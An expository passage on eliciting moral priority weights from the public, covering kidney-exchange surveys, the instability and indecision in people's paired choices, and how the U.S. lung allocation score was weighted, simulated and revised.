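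In a call for participants, Liu writes that the survey is anonymous, is available in English, Spanish and Chinese, and takes about 10 minutes per set. That allows about 40 seconds per question, which is a short time for dilemmas she describes as philosophically challenging. She also asks readers to share the survey on social media and with students, friends and family, so its respondents select themselves much as the Moral Machine's players did.

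The project's website, which carries a 2022 copyright date, gives no results, so it provides no evidence yet about whom people want a rescue robot to save first. Others could reuse its questions.

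## Kidney exchange weights learned from paired choices

A kidney exchange serves patients who have a willing living donor but cannot accept that donor's kidney, often because of blood type. For example, a woman may receive a stranger's kidney if her husband gives one of his to the stranger's sick brother. Programmes in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and elsewhere pool these patient-donor pairs and use software to find swaps, usually capped at two to four pairs. Surgeons perform all the operations in a swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Some programmes also run chains, which start with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. When several combinations of swaps are possible, the software has to pick one, which leaves some patients waiting.

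Most programmes guide this choice by weighting the possible transplants, and a committee often sets the weights ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn the weights from ordinary people instead. Unlike the Moral Machine's researchers, they began by asking which characteristics should count. They then put the resulting weights into matching software and simulated who would gain and lose.

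### Choosing the characteristics

They asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk to imagine a country writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list. Each person named four attributes that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. These five had the most support:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
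|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health habits, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three. The counts reflect what came to mind, which may differ from what people would accept. The researchers concede that more people might have approved of using criminal records if the survey had asked about them directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Keeping only three categories excluded dependents, the one closest to Alice's small child, although its supporters outnumbered its opponents by more than three to one.

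Each remaining attribute then got two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight different patients, who form 28 pairs. For every pair, another 289 Mechanical Turk workers each chose who should get the only available kidney, making 8,092 choices in total. They took seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice.

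### From choices to scores

To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest. Every patient has a score w, and the scores determine how likely people are to choose patient i over patient j:

P(i chosen over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

They illustrate it with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 respondents for each pair. Only the ratios between scores matter, so they fix a's score at 1. The scores that best fit the answers below are then 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

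| Pair | Respondents who chose the first patient | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 63 of 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.57) = 64% |
| a against c | 72 of 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.40) = 71% |
| b against c | 58 of 100 | 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40) = 59% |

The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable numbers have to account for three percentages. Applied to the real survey, the same method produced these scores:

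| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Yes | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Yes | 6% | 0.003 |

The model predicts that people will choose the first patient over the second 81 percent of the time (1 / 1.236). Its average prediction for the first patient against the other seven patients is 94 percent, the same as the share in the table. The fitting procedure makes every patient's predicted wins equal the actual ones, so this match is not evidence for the model. A proper test would check its predictions against the results for individual pairs or against new answers.

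The scores measure how reliably a crowd picks one patient over another, not degrees of moral importance. If all 289 people had thought one patient very slightly more deserving than another, the model would have put an enormous gap between their scores. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their top two patients, noting that a score more than four times as high doesn't mean that saving the first is more than four times as important. A robot that added up such scores would be treating agreement among people as strength of need.

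A rough check of the scores suggests that an attribute's weight varies with the patient's other attributes, though some of the variation may be chance. Skin cancer divides the score by 4.2 for a young light drinker, by 2.9 for a young heavy drinker, and by 2.9 and 4.1 for the two older patients. The simulations did not depend on fixed weights, because they used a separate score for each of the eight patients. Scoring every combination separately would be impractical for a robot with the 17 dispositions in Memon and colleagues' tests, which can combine in 131,072 ways.

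### Who gained and who lost

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest number of transplants possible. Then, among the combinations that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so two patients receive kidneys and one is left out. If the two competing patients are both 30, and one has had skin cancer while the other drank heavily, the patient who had skin cancer gets the kidney, with a score of 0.236 against 0.103. But the software would never choose a swap that saves two people over one that saves three, however high the two people's scores. The survey had not asked anyone to compare different numbers of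 patients, so the researchers thought it wrong to use the scores that way.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. They made half of the matches fail, to imitate the last-minute medical and logistical problems of real exchanges. About 61.7 percent of patients received a kidney in both versions. Without the scores, all eight types of patient received kidneys at about the same rate. With them, the highest-scoring type received a kidney nearly twice as often as the lowest. Compared with matching without scores, the rate rose substantially for the three highest-scoring types and fell substantially for the three lowest.

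Nearly all of this change affected pairs who were hard to match, meaning that the patient had blood type O, the donor had type AB, or both. Other pairs found a match at about the same high rate with or without the scores. The scores therefore greatly reduced the chance of a match for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood, but had little effect on one with an easily matched blood type. The survey's respondents never saw blood types, so they could not say whether they wanted this difference.

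In another test, the researchers kept the order of the eight patients but replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, and very little changed. A ranking would have been almost enough for this system, so it mattered little that the scores were hard to interpret. A robot that adds several grades per person needs more than a ranking, as the example of the grandmother with the toddler showed.

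Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Each attribute had only two values, such as an age of 30 or 70, and real patients would require more. Mechanical Turk workers may not represent the public. Whoever sets the priorities should also be able to get expert advice, for example on the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. Patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should take part too, but the researchers say they don't know the best mix of people, since medical training helps little in deciding how much a patient's small children should count.

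### Asking the same question again

Freedman and colleagues' respondents judged each pair only once, so the survey could measure agreement but not stability.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two patients. Six of these were repeated in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of two studies, the six questions appeared twice per session, so a participant could answer each one up to 20 times. The analysis covered the 52 people who completed at least half of the choices.

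The researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more frequent choice. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable. The measure can't fall below 50 percent, and someone who decided 20 answers by coin toss would average about 59 percent, because one side usually comes up more often.

On three clear cases, where more than 99 percent of all choices went to the same patient, people departed from their usual answer 1 percent of the time or less. They did so 12 to 14 percent of the time on three disputed cases. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent, but the highest average in the paper's tables is about 14. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six cases.

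A survey that asks a question only once cannot establish a person's usual answer, so it is more useful to know how often two answers from the same person differ. Judging from the published averages and their spread, they would differ about one time in five on the disputed cases.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals. When a window prompted people to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice. On one disputed case, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. The number of differences between the patients did not matter much either, since the patients in one of the clear cases differed on all five characteristics and answers were still 99 percent stable.

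Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, which gave every patient a priority score specific to that participant. Participants changed their choice more often when the two patients' scores were closer, and this closeness was the best predictor of such changes.

This makes it hard to learn where a person draws the line between two patients. Nearly everyone answers the easy questions the same way, so those answers reveal little about it. Answers to close questions reveal the most but are the least dependable. The problem may particularly affect active learning, which saves time by choosing each question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the method's usefulness depends on what the model assumes about people's preferences and on how much their answers are likely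 to vary.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' decisions in every possible case. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of cases. Part of the disagreement arose because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. To account for this, the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, and models fitted to those answers agreed on 89 percent of cases. The nine-point difference suggests that many participants weighed the patients differently from one session to the next.

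Models of different people agreed on 73 percent of cases, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. However, the comparison is uneven because the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions, which gave them up to ten times as many answers and made them less erratic. With equal amounts of data, participants would probably have agreed with themselves rather more than these figures suggest.

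### Change or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar rate of reversals. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Like the earlier study, it repeated six questions twice in every session. This time the patients differed on up to eight characteristics, including years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney.

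| | Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Departures from a person's usual answer | 1% or less on clear cases, 12–14% on disputed ones | 6–20%, depending on the question |
| What went with more reversals | Patients with close scores, longer response times | Patients with close scores, more characteristics in play, longer response times |

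These rates may be higher in the general public. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 404 came back often enough for the analysis, and those who dropped out may have been less careful.

To find out whether people were changing their minds or answering at random, Keswani and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic counted in each person's choices in each session. Participants with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Some of the less steady participants kept using many characteristics in much the same way. A larger group of 153 people, whose answers and estimated models were both less stable than average, gave the characteristics noticeably different importance from one session to the next.

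Models that were each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this last, unsteady group than for the steadiest participants. In three of four tests, the models' errors for the unsteady group also rose significantly as more questions separated a new answer from the ones used for training.

Retraining the model on recent answers assumes that the later answers are better. A person who starts by weighing eight characteristics and ends by looking only at years of life gained may have worked out what matters to her, or she may just be tired. A system should follow her last session if she has worked it out and her first if she was tired, but her choices would look identical. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers also need people's reasons. They add that their study lasted only days,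 and that changes over longer periods could be greater.

### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public to collect such reasons for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which characteristics should matter, then talked through three choices between patients. Two of the choices came from Boerstler and colleagues' disputed cases, and the participants also split on these, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

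Most participants said that giving each characteristic a weight and adding up the results described their approach well. But they could give only relative weights, not precise ones, and their reasoning often didn't fit such a formula.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or something similar. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, because they thought losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A model with fixed weights cannot represent either view, because it gives the second child as much weight as the first and the sixth year as much as the second.

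Weights also changed with the situation. Two participants thought dependents should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. Another gave waiting time more weight in one of two choices because the patients in it were otherwise more alike. Similarly, a traveller might want a robot to give precedence to a small child only when nobody nearby is ill, a condition that a single grade of 4 for small children cannot represent.

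One participant looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Such a rule is easy to state and to follow, but it can defeat any scoring system. Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and take three invented patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

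A comes before B because they would gain a similar number of years and A has more dependents. B comes before C for the same reason. But C comes before A because C would gain eight more years. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Since each patient wins once and loses once, the Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same score and predict an even chance for every pair. Its scores would therefore not distinguish someone who always followed the rule from someone who chose at random.

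Four participants changed their opinion on whether a characteristic mattered while they were explaining it. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then started using it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their judgements, and some of them said that more information might change their choice. If a survey leaves out such information, a person may imagine different facts on different days and give different answers without any change in values.

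The interviews are limited evidence because people don't always know why they chose as they did, and some participants confused their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend. The interviews also covered only 20 Americans, with three choices each, which is too few to show how common any of these habits is. A model can predict most of a person's choices without reasoning as the person does. But 17 of the 20 participants wanted AI used cautiously in this area, with substantial human oversight. One of them worried that an AI would not share her thought process and might therefore rank priorities differently.

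### Letting people decline to choose

All of these surveys made people pick a patient. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues gave 15 kidney choices to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer that a coin flip should decide. The second group chose the coin flip 30 percent of the time.

Analysts often assume that such answers can be ignored or split evenly between the two patients. If either assumption were right, the more popular patient's share of the vote would be about the same as in the group that had to choose. It was not:

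| Group and method of counting | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could choose the coin, coin answers ignored | 89% |
| Could choose the coin, each coin answer split in half | 77% |

Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the coin answers would have become votes for the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. Many people who ask for a coin flip seem to prefer one patient but do not want that preference to decide who gets a kidney.

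McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, but most left it to a coin flip when they could. A forced choice would therefore suggest that the public supports penalising a patient for one extra drink a week.

People may want a coin flip because the patients seem nearly equal, or because both seem to deserve the kidney so strongly that choosing is painful. Some may think it fairest to give each patient the same chance, and others may not want to be responsible for the choice. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tested mathematical versions of several such explanations against the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. No single explanation fitted everyone. Indecision between similar patients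 fitted best for 27 percent of them, and indecision between two appealing patients fitted best for 21 percent. These shares are rough because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites this work and an interview about a kidney choice as evidence that people feel undecided in paired comparisons and can say so. It also argues formally that, under certain assumptions, indecision about individual cases reveals indecision between whole rules. For example, a person who can't choose between a parent with ten years to gain and a childless patient with twenty may be torn between a policy that counts dependents and one that counts only years.

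How a robot should handle an undecided answer depends on the user's reason for it. Serving whoever arrives first may be acceptable if the user thinks two people have equal claims, but not if she wants them to have equal chances, because the faster walker will tend to arrive first. An elderly man with a sore leg, for example, would lose more often than he would in a coin flip.

### What one session can support

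Suppose Alice answers 60 questions in an app about whom a robot should serve first, and a model then predicts nearly all her answers. The fit shows that she was fairly consistent in that session, but not that she would give the same answers next week or want a robot to act on them.

The risk is greatest where Alice's totals are close. Her grades put the woman who is in a hurry and dislikes crowds one point ahead of the man with a health condition. If Alice would choose the woman 11 times out of 20, she has only a slight preference, but a robot that always serves the person with the higher score would choose the woman every time.

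Combining many people's answers doesn't remove this problem. In one disputed case from Boerstler and colleagues, 53 percent of all choices went to one patient, while people departed from their usual answer about 14 percent of the time. A grade based on that majority would be hard to defend.

Repeating every question would be a lot of work for patients. Only 29 of the 82 people who joined the larger two-week study completed all ten sessions, and a hospital could hardly expect a higher completion rate. It could instead repeat only the questions where a different answer would change whom the robot serves, leave several days between the two attempts, and include an option for people who don't want to choose. Anyone who reverses an answer could then explain why. If Alice says she has reconsidered health conditions, her later answer should count. If she says she can't decide between the two people,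 the app should record that instead of a grade.

Even perfectly stable answers would show only that a judgement is settled. A person who always puts the heavy drinker last might be worried about how long the kidney will survive, or might feel contempt for the drinker, and the model would learn the same weight in either case.

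## Lung allocation weights set with patients and clinicians

Freedman and colleagues advised against using their kidney weights in a real exchange, but the United States now allocates lungs using weights that people helped set. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for sharing organs from deceased donors, asked patients, clinicians and members of the public how much various considerations should count. Since March 9, 2023, it has ranked lung patients by a points score that draws on their answers. According to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, 3,710 people joined the waiting list in 2024, while surgeons transplanted 3,340 deceased-donor lungs.

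### How the score orders patients

The older rules sorted patients into 36 classes by characteristics such as age, blood type and distance from the donor. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a paper for OPTN's board, give an example of the trouble this caused. A patient 251 nautical miles away with a compatible blood type could not move ahead of one 249 miles away with an identical type, however much sicker the first patient was. The new system replaces the classes with a sum:

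score = Σ weight × rating

Every patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each of nine attributes. Urgency, for example, has a weight of 25 percent, so a patient with an urgency rating of 75.608 earns 18.902 points for it. The table shows the weights that took effect in 2023.

| What earns points | Weight | How the rating works |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25% | Rises faster as death gets closer |
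| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25% | Rises by the same amount for each extra day |
| Blood type that few donors match | 5% | Steep curve |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5% | Steep curve |
| Height that few donors match | 5% | Steep curve |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20% | All or nothing |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5% | All or nothing |
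| Low travel costs | 5% | Falls with distance, most sharply between 45 and 90 nautical miles |
| Other benefits of being close to the donor | 5% | Full marks within 45 nautical miles, then a sharp fall |

The shape of a rating can matter as much as its weight. OPTN's lung committee, which designed the score, curved the urgency rating because each day matters more to a patient who has few left. One day is a quarter of the time left for a patient who can wait four days, but only 1 percent for a patient who can wait 100 days. The conditions in Memon and colleagues' profiles are either true or false, so they can't reflect such differences in degree.

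Publishing the weights also lets anyone work out how much each factor counts against the others. Being under 18 is worth 20 points, as much as 80 points on the urgency rating (0.25 × 80 = 20). A patient who joins the list at 17 therefore has a 20-point advantage over an otherwise identical patient who joins at 18. If the score is wrong for a patient, the hospital can request an exception, which nine members of a 12-person review board consider. They can adjust anything except the points for distance.

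### How paired comparisons become weights

To find out what people wanted, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty published in 1980. Participants compare two considerations at a time and say which is more important and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). In the kidney surveys, participants instead answered questions about particular patients.

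Suppose a nurse says that giving children access is twice as important as urgency and four times as important as survival after the transplant. She also says that urgency is three times as important as survival. Her answers fill a matrix, with the reciprocal of each comparison on the other side of the diagonal.

| | Children | Urgency | Survival | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
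| Children | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Urgency | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Survival | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 3.58, gives the weights. Saaty's own procedure takes the weights from the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the same result when there are only three considerations.

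The nurse's answers do not quite fit together. If children are twice as important as urgency, and urgency is three times as important as survival, then children should be six times as important as survival, but she said four. The consistency ratio measures how serious such mismatches are. Multiply the numbers in any row by the three weights, add the results and divide by that row's own weight. For children, this gives (1 × 0.558 + 2 × 0.320 + 4 × 0.122) / 0.558, or about 3.02. The other rows give the same number, called λ. For perfectly consistent answers, λ equals n, the number of considerations. Before rounding, it is 3.018 here, so:

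consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = (3.018 − 3) / 2 = 0.009

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index = 0.009 / 0.58 ≈ 0.016

The random index, 0.58 for three considerations, is the average consistency index of matrices filled in at random. Saaty's usual limit for the ratio is 0.10, and the nurse's ratio is well below it. If she had instead called survival twice as important as children, her answers would have been circular and the ratio would have been 0.63. The method would still have produced weights of 33, 38 and 29 percent, which without the ratio would suggest that she finds the three considerations almost equally important.

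Because the answers are ratios, the weights have a true zero, which is needed to add them up. But people probably don't mean the ratios literally. OPTN's version labels a 3 "moderate", so someone who finds one goal moderately more important than another is recorded as finding it three times as important. On a whole-number scale, even the slightest preference is recorded as finding one goal twice as important.

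### Who took part in 2020

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the answers of 196 people. Of these, 44 percent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 percent were patients, relatives or donors. The rest were laboratory staff, other professionals, members of the public and staff of organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from donors. Participants made 15 comparisons, one for each pair of six considerations, and one more about two kinds of efficiency. Those who finished in one session took eight minutes on average, or 30 seconds per comparison.

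According to minutes published by OPTN (2020), the patient group had 57 participants. Two-thirds were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17 percent, about ten people, were candidates waiting for lungs or their relatives. Many came from the Washington, D.C., area because a committee member there had encouraged patients to take part. OPTN staff told the committee that informed participants mattered more than a very large sample. That aim is reasonable, but spending eight minutes on an online form is little evidence that participants were well informed.

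Alcorn's main comparison gives each of the six groups equal influence, whatever its size. This stops the hospital professionals from dominating, but it also cuts the patients' share of the influence from 31 percent to 17 percent. Each laboratory professional counts about 11 times as much as each hospital professional, because the laboratory group made up only 4 percent of participants.

Calculated this way, access for children had the highest weight, at 22 percent. But Alcorn found wide variation within the groups. Among both patients and hospital professionals, some strongly favored urgency over survival after the transplant and others strongly favored the reverse, so the average showed only a moderate preference. Hospital professionals were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organizations put former living donors first, while every other group put them last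 or second to last.

The written comments explain some of these differences. Several people objected that 18 was an arbitrary boundary, and one suggested separate tiers for younger children and for teenagers, who are often the size of adults. Some saw priority for former donors as a fair reward for generosity, while others objected that a reward would mean the donation was no longer a gift. Participants also complained that one year of survival, the measure used in the question, was too short a goal for a lung transplant.

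### Weights inferred from past allocation

OPTN and RTI International, a research institute, also used a revealed preference analysis to work out what weights the old rules implied. They estimated which weights would most closely reproduce the ordered lists of patients that the old rules had produced for each donor. By this estimate, the old rules gave proximity 81 percent of the weight, while the community and the lung committee each gave it about 10 percent.

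Alcorn cautions that the 81 percent comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for a transplant. With less extreme distances, proximity still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81 percent. For example, if the 81 points fell evenly with distance, which is a simplification, a patient 1,000 nautical miles away would lose only about 18 of them. The other considerations are worth 19 points in total, so proximity would account for about half of the weight. Miller and Alcorn leave out this caveat when they contrast the old system with what the community wanted.

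The same problem affects the community's weights, because people can't settle how important a consideration is until they know how much it can vary. Urgency may matter more than being under 18 when one patient has two days left and the other has a year, but less when their remaining time differs by only a week. One participant rated urgency and being under 18 equally because the exercise gave no other background on the young patient.

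Inferred weights also describe what a system has done, without showing whether anyone approved of it. For lungs from adult donors, the old rules even put adults ahead of children. Similarly, a hospital that inferred priority grades from its porters' past deliveries could turn an old habit into a rule.

### From the exercise to the policy

The table lists each weight from the old rules to the policy in force in 2026. In the community column, the six groups have equal influence, and the weights don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

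| Consideration | Old rules, inferred | Community, 2020 | Committee, first answers | Committee, final answers | In force from 2023 | In force from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 29% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 13% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age (under 18, except in the old rules) | 4% | 22% | 26% | 31% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Hard to match | 5% | 18% | 19%* | 17% | 15% | 14.2% |
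| Former living donor | – | 11% | 9% | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Proximity or efficient placement | 81% | 10% | 9% | 6% | 10% | 15% |

*Alcorn's table gives 10 percent here, but the committee's weights would then add up to only 91 percent. A weight of 19 percent would bring the total to 100 and fit the 54–46 split between equity and utility that he reports for the committee, so the 10 is probably an error.

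In October 2020, OPTN staff asked committee members to study the comments, compare their own answers with the community's and sometimes argue for the view they disagreed with. The members then planned to repeat the exercise. This process evidently did not bring them into agreement with the community. The final answers published by OPTN (2021) are further from the community's than the first ones on four of the six considerations (urgency, children, former donors and efficient placement), and only the weight on survival clearly moved closer.

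Simulation had more effect. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, first tested four sets of weights. One was close to the committee's final answers. Another kept most of those weights but made urgency and survival equal, as the community roughly had. The other two put 40 percent on efficient placement and 40 percent on patients who were hard to match.

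The committee replaced one-year survival with five-year survival, partly because participants had complained. SRTR had found that it could predict five-year survival about as reliably. The change was sensible, but it altered the meaning of a weight that people had already chosen. Some participants had probably been thinking of longer survival anyway, and OPTN could have found out by asking them about that weight again.

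SRTR then simulated six more sets of weights with the new measure. The table shows four of them.

| Rules simulated | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance, donor to recipient (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.38% | 195 |
| Urgency and survival equal, 10% on placement (adopted) | 260 | 23.44% | 353 |
| Urgency and survival equal, 15% on placement | 269 | 23.64% | 283 |
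| Urgency and survival equal, 20% on placement | 280 | 24.08% | 236 |
| Urgency double survival, 10% on placement | 231 | 23.71% | 345 |

Replacing the old classes mattered much more than the exact weights. The worst of the six alternatives had 155 fewer deaths on the waiting list than the old rules and 49 more than the best alternative.

The committee chose to weight urgency and survival equally, although doubling the weight on urgency would have prevented another 29 simulated deaths on the waiting list. Miller and Alcorn justify the choice by citing the community's preference and a chart in which equal weights save the most lives before and after transplant combined. The figures in the table do not obviously support the chart. Equal weights lower the death rate after transplant by 0.27 percentage points, so offsetting the 29 deaths would take about 10,700 recipients, or roughly three years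 of transplants at the 2024 rate. The chart may count deaths differently.

Miller and Alcorn also tell the board that the community wanted each of these two considerations to make up about a quarter of the score, and hard-to-match patients about 40 percent. The corresponding weights in Alcorn's table are 18, 19 and 18 percent. The exercise therefore supports giving urgency and survival equal weight, but not the size of those weights.

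The committee lowered its weight for children from 31 percent to 20, close to the community's figure, after looking at simulated results for children. An analysis by MIT researchers found that raising this weight above 30 percent brought them no further benefit. It also found that a weight above 10 percent for blood type could leave patients with types A and AB worse off than those with O and B, so the committee kept that weight at 5 percent. Former donors received 5 percent, less than half the community's figure. OPTN's ethics committee had supported giving them some priority.

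### What happened after March 2023

OPTN (2024) compared the first year with the year before and found that the transplant rate rose 16 percent, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years. The combined rate of deaths on the waiting list and removals of patients who had become too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years.

Simulations of the version that OPTN adopted had predicted that deaths on the waiting list would fall by 40 percent and that the transplant rate would fall by about 10 percent, because patients who could safely wait would do so for longer. The transplant rate rose instead. One likely reason is that the supply of lungs grew. In its report on 2024, SRTR describes a significant expansion in donors, especially older donors and those declared dead after their hearts stopped. A comparison of two years cannot separate the effect of more lungs from the effect of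 ranking patients better, so OPTN cannot credit the score with the whole improvement.

Survival after transplant is harder to judge. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* shows the same six-month survival before and after the change. But a quarter of the score depended on five-year survival, and the first patients to receive lungs under the new policy will not reach five years until March 2028.

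The weights for children and former donors affect few people. SRTR counted fewer than 30 lung transplants in children in 2024, and OPTN found that the death rate among children on the list was similar after 18 months. Fewer than ten former living donors had joined the list, and all of them received lungs. A large weight for a rare characteristic therefore has little effect on everyone else. A robot that gave the same 20 points to elderly people in a hospital with many elderly patients would constantly change the order in which it helped people.

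Women benefited from the new score, though a gap remains. HealthDay's *Women Continue to Be Less Likely to Receive Lung Transplants Than Men* reports a study of 6,878 adults by Cho and colleagues at Drexel University. After adjustment for other differences, women's transplant rate was about 0.68 times men's in the year before the new score and 0.84 times in the year after. The score's points for height may have helped, since women are shorter on average and fewer donors' lungs fit them.

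### Correcting the blood-type points

Patients with blood type O can receive organs only from type O donors, but type O organs can go to patients of any type, so type O patients wait longer when others receive them. The committee had expected a weight of 5 percent for blood type to even out access, and it had promised to watch the results.

Weiss, Weibel and Mupfudze (2023) gave the committee its first results in *Lung Continuous Distribution Three Month Monitoring Report* on July 13, four months after the score took effect. On September 27, OPTN changed how the score treats blood type. Type O patients received transplants at a higher rate afterwards, according to the 18-month report.

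The correction reduced the problem but did not solve it. OPTN (2025) compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the new score. Patients of all blood types had higher transplant rates and shorter waits, and deaths on the waiting list fell significantly for types O and B. But transplant rates rose more for types A, B and AB than for type O, so the gap widened. Checking only whether each group had improved would not have revealed this.

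In October 2025, the committee reviewed simulations in which the weight for blood type varied from 0 to 50 percent. Higher weights reduced the gap between blood types but did not close it, while deaths and travel distances stayed about the same. Changing how many points each blood type receives could reduce the gap further. With the weight at 5 percent, even giving type A patients no points helped type O patients only slightly, because type O already had the maximum. The committee decided to propose to the board a new way of handling blood type. It also discussed keeping some type O lungs available for urgent patients of other types, since those patients could die under a strict ban.

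*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review published in February 2026, reaches a similar overall verdict. It finds more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, but also remaining gaps for patients with blood type O. One of its co-authors, Matthew Hartwig, chaired the lung committee, so the review is not an entirely independent check.

### When staff do not follow the order

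The same review reports that more lungs are going to patients out of sequence. Organ procurement organizations offer each organ to patients in order of their scores, but sometimes skip ahead because the donor's family cannot wait or a hospital declines late. They did this with about 15 percent of lungs in 2024. One committee member estimated that offering a lung to the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, since hospitals have an hour for their first reply and then 30 minutes for each patient.

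The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the rise to the 2023 score. The rise had been greatest where lungs now travelled farther. Skipping may also hurt the patients the score was meant to help. When staff followed the order, 87 percent of type O donors' lungs went to type O patients, compared with 78 percent when they didn't.

One remedy was to give nearby patients more points, so that staff would have less reason to skip patients. The committee tested this in simulations. According to minutes from OPTN (2025), 12 members voted on November 17, 2025, to leave the weight unchanged and keep monitoring. Skipping had declined in recent months without any change to the score, and the simulations suggested that the remedy would slightly reduce transplants for children and short patients. When members were asked which option they would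 choose if they had to, nine picked a weight of 15 percent with a new distance scale, and three abstained.

Three days later, OPTN records, the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the fallback, a 15 percent weight for distance, as an emergency measure. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the new weights, which reduce all the other weights in the same proportion. Being under 18 is therefore still worth 80 points on the urgency rating, but the full points for distance now equal about 64 points on that rating, up from 40.

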